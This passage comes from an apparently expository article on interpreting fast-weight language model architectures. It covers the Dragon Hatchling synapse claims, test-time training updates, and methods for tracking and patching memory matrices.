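where $y_t$ contains the activations that the previous layer passes on at token $t$, and $x_t$ the activations they help to produce in the current layer. The synapse between neurons $i$ and $j$ therefore grows when $y_i$ and $x_j$ are active in succession. The matrix $U$ makes old entries fade or encodes their position. To read the memory, the layer multiplies it by $x_t$, so this is linear attention with $x$ as both key and query and $y$ as the value.

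BDH should be easier to interpret than a standard transformer because its neurons pass through a ReLU, which makes single neurons natural units to study, and because every layer uses the same trained weights. In one part of a 24-million-parameter model, only 46,820 of the 67 million possible connections between 8,192 neurons exceeded a threshold meant to separate strong connections from noise. An analyst could start with these fixed connections, as in work on InceptionV1.

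Only about 5 percent of the neurons are active for a typical token, although training did not penalise activity. Activity also falls when the input is predictable. In one test, a small model repeatedly read the same random eight-letter word. Between 4 and 7.5 percent of the neurons in its second layer were active while it memorised the word, and about 2.5 percent were active during the repetitions.

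Sparse activity could make a synapse more specific than the neurons it joins. If one neuron responds to money and weather and another to money and sport, usually only money activates both. If two neurons are each active on 5 percent of tokens, independently of each other, their synapse grows on only one token in 400.

Kosowski and colleagues searched a model trained on European Parliament transcripts for synapses that distinguish sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found one that strengthens at currency names and another that strengthens at country names. The currency synapse responds to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it does not depend on a particular word.

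The test of the currency synapse used 50 sentences that ChatGPT wrote about European currencies and 50 that it wrote about European politics without mentioning currencies. Across all pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence, the currency sentence had the higher synapse value about 95 percent of the time. The synapse clearly carries information about currencies, but the comparison does not rule out a broader meaning, such as money or trade, because the other sentences were all about politics. The correlation also does not show that the model uses the synapse. Testing that would require changing the synapse's value and checking whether the translation of a currency name changes. Results from a few selected synapses are also weak evidence of how many others have a single meaning.

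A further difficulty is that the trained version of BDH stores the smaller matrix $E\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. $E$ is a trained matrix that compresses the neurons' activations, and the researchers reconstruct the synapses from the recorded activity. With 32,768 neurons and a compressed dimension of 256, $\sigma$ would have about a billion entries per layer, but the stored matrix has 8.4 million. Many different sets of synapses therefore produce the same stored matrix. If $E$ added two neurons together, for example, synapses of 2 and 0 would have the same effect as synapses of 1 and 1. A synapse accurately records which neurons were active, but later computation depends only on $E\sigma$.

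In another experiment, Kosowski and colleagues at Pathway did intervene on the trained weights. They fine-tuned one copy of an English-Spanish translation model on French and another on Portuguese, then merged the two by placing their neurons side by side. Without further training, the merged model translated into English almost as well as the separate models, with losses of 0.40 and 0.39 compared with 0.36 and 0.34. When translating from English, it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish, and its losses more than doubled. The researchers see the result as a sign that BDH keeps concepts apart, but it seems to do so much less well for the languages it writes in.

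Outside checks have so far addressed easier questions than the synapse claim. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) reports training a 25.3-million-parameter model on 100 million bytes of Polish text. Its stated goal was to verify that the architecture could be trained and sampled, so it did not test the synapse claim. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* goes further than the published evidence by presenting single-concept synapses as a general property that makes interpretability "inherent". In a comment on the Hugging Face page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, the developers said they planned to publish notebooks for the synapse experiments, which would make the claim easier to check.

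### Models that learn at test time

Test-time training gives the memory more structure. The fast weights form a small network $f_W$ inside the model, and each token changes them by a step of gradient descent. *Select-TTT* (2026) gives the usual update as

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla_W\, L\big(f_W(k),\, v\big)$$

where the loss $L$ measures how badly the small network predicts the value $v$ from the key $k$. If the network is a single matrix and $L$ is half the squared error, this is exactly the delta rule with $\beta = \eta$. Starting from zero, its first step is Hebbian. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) accordingly treats test-time training as a special case of fast weights.

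How the weights are updated affects what a circuit would look like. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) describes an update that stores each value under the key of the preceding token. After the sequence A B, the memory would hold B under A, so one layer could continue a repeated passage without the separate previous-token head that transformers use for induction.

If the small network has several layers with nonlinear functions between them, its output is no longer a weighted sum of stored values. An analyst can still divide up each layer's weights. Suppose that at step $j$ a layer receives the input $h_j$, and that $e_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a later input $h$, the updated layer outputs

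$$W_0 h - \eta \sum_j e_j\, (h_j \cdot h)$$

where $W_0$ contains its starting weights. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this kind of formula for ordinary training, to show how individual training examples contribute to a network's later predictions. In test-time training, the examples would be earlier tokens in the text. Holding each $e_j$ fixed gives an exact breakdown for the layer, but each $e_j$ depended on the whole small network as it was at that step. The breakdown therefore does not explain why a token left the trace it did.

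Updating the weights after every token is slow on parallel hardware. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a method that instead evaluates the gradients for several tokens at one shared state. These tokens do not affect one another's gradients, so an analyst would have fewer interactions to trace.

Many test-time training designs replace attention with new recurrent layers. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) instead adapts the approach to existing language models, which could make test-time training more common. If such a model updates an MLP layer while processing text, a transcoder trained on the original layer will gradually stop matching it. Research on these models has focused on architecture and efficiency, and interpretability studies of them are hard to find.

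### Tools for changing connections

An analyst of fast weights would need to track connections over time. For a key direction $u$ and a value direction $w$, the analyst can plot the connection strength $w^T M_t u$ against the token number $t$. In the first text about Anna, the connection from Anna to the cup jumps from 0 to 1 at the first sentence, and under the delta rule it drops back to 0 if Anna later gets the box. In linear attention without decay, each jump equals $(w \cdot v_t)(k_t \cdot u)$, so the plot also shows which token caused it. The Dragon Hatchling study contains simple plots of this kind for its currency and country synapses, but each direction there is a single neuron chosen by a search.

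Patching the memory would test whether a connection matters. Researchers have already patched the recurrent states of Mamba, and replacing a whole memory matrix works the same way, but it transfers every association at once. To change only what Anna has, an experimenter can add the difference between the two values under Anna's key:

$$M_1 + (\text{box} - \text{cup})\,\text{Anna}^T = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

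The query for Anna now returns the box, and the query for Ben returns the same answer as before because the two keys are perpendicular. If Ben's key were (0.6, 0.8), his answer would change by 60 percent of the change in Anna's. In BDH, the experimenter would have to make the edit in the compressed matrix, where it could affect many synapses.

When an experimenter measures a patch's effect also matters. In linear attention, a patch leaves later writes in the same layer unchanged, but with the delta rule or test-time training it changes how the model corrects its memory. If a later sentence gives Anna the cup, a write with $\beta = 1$ erases the patch completely. An experimenter who measured the effect only at the end of the text would then wrongly conclude that the association had never mattered.

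The least developed tool is a way to find features of the update rule, meaning the properties of a token that determine what the model stores and under which key. In linear attention, part of this can be read from the trained weights. If a token's residual stream is a sum of features $u_a$ with strengths $s_a$, the token adds

$$v k^T = \sum_{a,b} s_a s_b\, (W_V u_a)(W_K u_b)^T$$

to the memory. Each pair of features writes a fixed pattern, scaled by how strongly both are present. A pair consisting of "cup" and "owned by Anna" would store the cup under Anna in any text. As with attention scores, an analyst would have to sort the many pairs by size. For the delta rule, the list would also have to include what the memory already contains. For a multilayer network that learns at test time, even a complete list of pairs would not be enough, because the same token can write a different pattern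 each time the network has changed.
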